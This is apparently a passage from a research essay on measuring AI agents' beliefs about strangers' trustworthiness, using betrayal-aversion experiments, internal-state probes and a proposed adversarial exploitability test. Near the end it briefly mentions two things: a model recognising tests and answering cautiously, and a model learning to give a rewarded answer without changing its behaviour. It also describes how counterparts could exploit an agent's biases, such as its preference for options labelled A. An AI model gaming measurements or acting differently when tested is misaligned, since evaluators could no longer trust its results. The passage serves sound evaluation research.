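Bohnet and Zeckhauser showed in an experiment with 145 people that people treat a risk that depends on a stranger differently from a lottery. Each decision-maker could take a certain $10 or a risk that would pay either $15 or $8. The two options had the same expected payoff when the chance of $15 was 29%. Decision-makers stated the lowest chance of $15 they would accept. If the true chance, which they didn't know, was at least that high, they took the risk. Otherwise they received the $10. This rule gave them no reason to misstate their answer.

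There were three versions, each with different participants:

| What determined the outcome | Average lowest chance accepted |
|---|---|
| A lottery that affected only the decision-maker | 37% |
| A lottery that also paid a second person, who made no choice | 32% |
| The second person's choice | 54% |

In the last two versions, the second person received $15 when the decision-maker did and $22 when the decision-maker got only $8. The version with a passive second person therefore allowed for the effects of generosity and feelings about unequal payoffs, and its results didn't differ significantly from the plain lottery's. People demanded much better odds when another person could betray them. Of the 31 second players, 9 (29%) actually chose the trustworthy option.

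This gap would mislead a researcher who used lotteries to correct for attitudes to risk. Suppose a person accepts a lottery with a 32% chance of winning but refuses to trust a stranger for the same payoffs. The researcher would infer that this person thinks fewer than 32% of strangers are trustworthy. But if the person needs at least a 54% chance that a stranger is trustworthy, their belief could be anything below 54%.

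Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to the extra hurt of being betrayed. They acknowledge that people may instead dislike losing control, having to judge a stranger or depending on someone's kindness. They think the betrayal explanation fits better with other experiments, in which employers paid to punish workers who had abused their trust. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues report that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Turkey, were also less willing to take risks on a person than on chance.

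Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) argue in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that people respond differently to unknown odds when those odds concern other people, and that this can explain their experimental results without any fear of betrayal. But *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, which varies how participants' uncertainty about the other person is resolved, still finds a substantial effect of betrayal aversion. Whichever explanation is right, using a lottery doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

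The error can also go the other way. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4's characters that they had a 46% chance of a good outcome. 72% of the characters took the risk when the outcome depended on another player's choice, but only 21% did when it was a gamble. People showed a smaller difference in the same direction (54% and 29%), perhaps because this experiment asked for a yes or no while Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked for a minimum chance. Using a lottery to correct GPT-4's choices would have made it seem to expect far more honesty than it did.

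One way to avoid some of these problems is to let the agent bet on how a stranger will treat somebody else. The agent can't be betrayed, and its bet doesn't affect what the stranger receives, so generosity and a sense of obligation shouldn't influence its choice. It may still dislike unknown odds, but two bets can reveal this. Suppose the agent values a bet that pays a prize if the stranger is honest as much as a 60% chance of the same prize, and a bet that pays if the stranger cheats as much as a 30% chance. The stranger must do one or the other, so if the figures reflected only consistent beliefs, they would add up to 100% instead of 90%. If the agent's dislike of unknown odds lowered both figures equally, by 5 points each, it believes that 65% of strangers are honest.

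Li, Turmunkh and Wakker note in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* that experiments on this subject have lagged behind theory because researchers lacked ways to separate beliefs from attitudes to unknown odds. They point to a method by Baillon and co-authors that does so. Another problem with using such methods on a language model is that the model may not care about the prize. Yamin and colleagues observe that researchers usually assume people prefer more money, but that this is a strong assumption about a model. Researchers can instruct a model to maximise its profit, but this may also make it expect others to be selfish.

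### Reading internal representations

Researchers who can read a model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look there for information about the counterpart. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict a hidden fact about the game from the model's internal state just before it acted.

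The models played three kinds of game. The first was a repeated matrix game in which each player chose one of two actions, and the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer. The second was a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word. Everyone gives a one-word clue, and the players who know the word try to work out who doesn't.

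Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes with the models' stated answers on five tasks. The probes were more accurate at identifying the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the player who didn't know the secret word. The stated answers were more accurate for the secret word itself, where the researchers had to read the internal state in a cruder way. An agent's statements can therefore make it seem less well informed than it is.

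A probe might do some of the reasoning that researchers attribute to the model. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the information in the prompt. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which requires little more than counting past actions. But it did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium, so the model must have worked out something that wasn't directly available in the prompt.

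The models became worse at updating as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues told them that the opponent was one of two types and compared each change in the decoded belief with the change Bayes' rule required. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. An agent like this would be slow to react to a seller that was honest at first and then started to cheat.

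Llama's internal state also contained the clearest traces of the opponent's first and most recent moves. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they didn't test this strategy.

Probes have weaknesses as a measure of belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers train probes with the correct answers, which adds information from outside the model. A probe shows that the model's internal state contains some information, but the model may not use it. Researchers would also have to train a probe for baseline assumptions on cases where the model has some evidence about a stranger, so the probe's reading might not mean much when the model has none.

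### When an agent doesn't act on what it knows

Sobotka and colleagues also found that in about 95% of the repeated matrix games, the best response to the model's decoded belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. This figure counts even tiny improvements, so it could include a game in which the model chose the better action 99% of the time. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama achieved only about 34% of the possible gain over random choice, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have captured about 96% of the remaining gain.

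Part of the problem was that Llama preferred options labelled A. It often chose the better action with a probability above 90% when that action was labelled A, but was much less likely to choose it when it was labelled B. Swapping the order of the options didn't help, because the preference was for the letter, not the position.

Changing the decoded belief had a limited effect on the models' choices. The experiment shifted each model's internal state in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the models' choices towards those they made against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected choices more strongly but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

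The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so these results probably exaggerate the problem for agents that reason first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did reason first, showed little preference for particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, and acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

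An accurate belief doesn't protect an agent that fails to act on it. If 40% of sellers are honest, and an agent gains 4 by buying from an honest seller and loses 6 by buying from a dishonest one, an agent that always buys loses 2 per deal on average. That holds whether its internal state correctly implies that 40% of sellers are honest or it thinks 95% are. A seller could also exploit an agent's preference for options labelled A by labelling "pay now" as A and "inspect first" as B, whatever the agent believed about sellers.

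Good choices don't prove that an agent has an accurate belief. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' tests, the models had to identify the opponent's type by working out which of two sets of payoffs applied. The probes were least accurate in this test, yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that Llama may have relied directly on the opponent's past actions.

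### Testing whether the belief causes the losses

Researchers could test whether a baseline assumption makes an agent exploitable by changing the assumption and checking whether the agent's losses change. The design below combines parts of the methods described so far and is a proposal, not an established test.

The researchers would give several copies of one agent different beliefs about strangers. The easiest way is to tell one copy that 40% of sellers in this market are honest and another that 90% are. Training the copies on different documents, as Kumar and colleagues did, might produce more lasting beliefs, but it can change much else about the agent. The researchers would therefore measure each copy's beliefs, generosity and attitude to risk to check that only the beliefs had changed.

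All the copies would have the same options and payoffs, such as a gain of 4 and a loss of 6. The beliefs should lie on opposite sides of a point where the best choice changes, because comparing beliefs that lead to the same choice would reveal nothing.

The researchers would then search for the counterpart that profits most at each copy's expense. They could train a model for this, much as researchers trained adversaries against a frozen version of KataGo. Each search should run for the same number of conversations, such as 10,000. The researchers should then test the best counterpart from each search against the same copy in new deals, because some of its apparent success during the search will have been luck.

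For a single deal in which the agent can only buy or refuse, the most profitable counterpart always cheats. The results would then help to distinguish an agent that acts on its belief from one that ignores it and buys half the time:

| Agent | Average payoff if told 40% are honest | Average payoff if told 90% are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on its belief | 0 | −6 |
| Ignores its belief | −3 | −3 |

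If the copies' losses differ as in the top row, the baseline assumption affects how exploitable the agent is. If the losses are about the same, something else makes the agent exploitable. Most real agents would probably fall in between. The researchers could also have a simple program read the agent's stated belief and choose the best response for it. If the copy told 40% then stopped losing, its losses must have come from its failure to act on what it believed.

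Trying each counterpart against the other copies would also help. A counterpart that succeeds only against the trusting copy probably exploits its trust, while one that succeeds equally well against all of them exploits a more general weakness. The copies should also meet honest counterparts, because an agent that refuses every deal would avoid losses to cheats but earn nothing.

Detecting small differences takes many deals. If the agent can gain up to 4 or lose up to 6 on each deal, researchers may need about 800 deals per copy before a difference of 0.5 per deal is twice its standard error.

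A search that finds no profitable counterpart is weak evidence that none exists. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a serious weakness, a search with 1,000 independent attempts will miss it 37% of the time. The hardened KataGo, for example, seemed safe from the original adversary until the researchers trained that adversary further. The largest loss found is therefore only a minimum estimate of how much the agent could lose. Researchers should report the size of the search alongside it, and ideally show how the loss grows as the search gets larger, because two copies of an agent might lose the same amount to a very thorough search even though one is much easier to exploit with a few attempts.

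### Checking the measurements

Taylor's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly about properties such as spite and punitiveness, but its suggestions for checking measurements also apply to baseline assumptions. One suggestion is to measure the same property in different ways and see whether the results agree. For example, if an agent says that 70% of sellers are honest, its choices between deals and its bets on strangers should imply a similar figure.

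When the results disagree, Taylor suggests checking which measurement better predicts behaviour in new situations. Suppose an agent says that 70% of sellers are honest, but its choices imply 90%. Researchers could give it a different task, such as hiring an unknown contractor, and see whether it pays for checks that would be worthwhile at 70% but not at 90%. Agreement between two methods isn't enough to show that they are accurate, because they can share a flaw. For example, a model that recognises both as tests may answer cautiously in both.

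Researchers can also check whether small changes, such as different wording, alter the result. If a measured belief moved from 40% to 80% when "seller" became "vendor", it would be of little use for predicting losses. Sobotka and colleagues changed the labels and order of the actions and rewrote the matrix games as decisions by the head of a company. Their main findings about beliefs held up, although the smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy in the business version.

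Taylor also recommends looking for cases where a measurement is wrong. Researchers could build agents whose beliefs and preferences they already know, such as a simple program that assumes 50% of strangers are honest but also values strangers' gains. If a method reports that this program assumes 70%, the program's generosity has inflated the estimate of its trust.

These checks can't show directly that a measurement will predict what an agent does when the stakes are very high, because researchers can't safely reproduce such situations. Taylor therefore proposes testing how well measurements predict behaviour across the situations researchers can observe. Taylor also warns that a measurement becomes much less useful if developers train their models on it. A model rewarded for saying that 70% of strangers are honest might learn to give that answer without changing how it deals with them.
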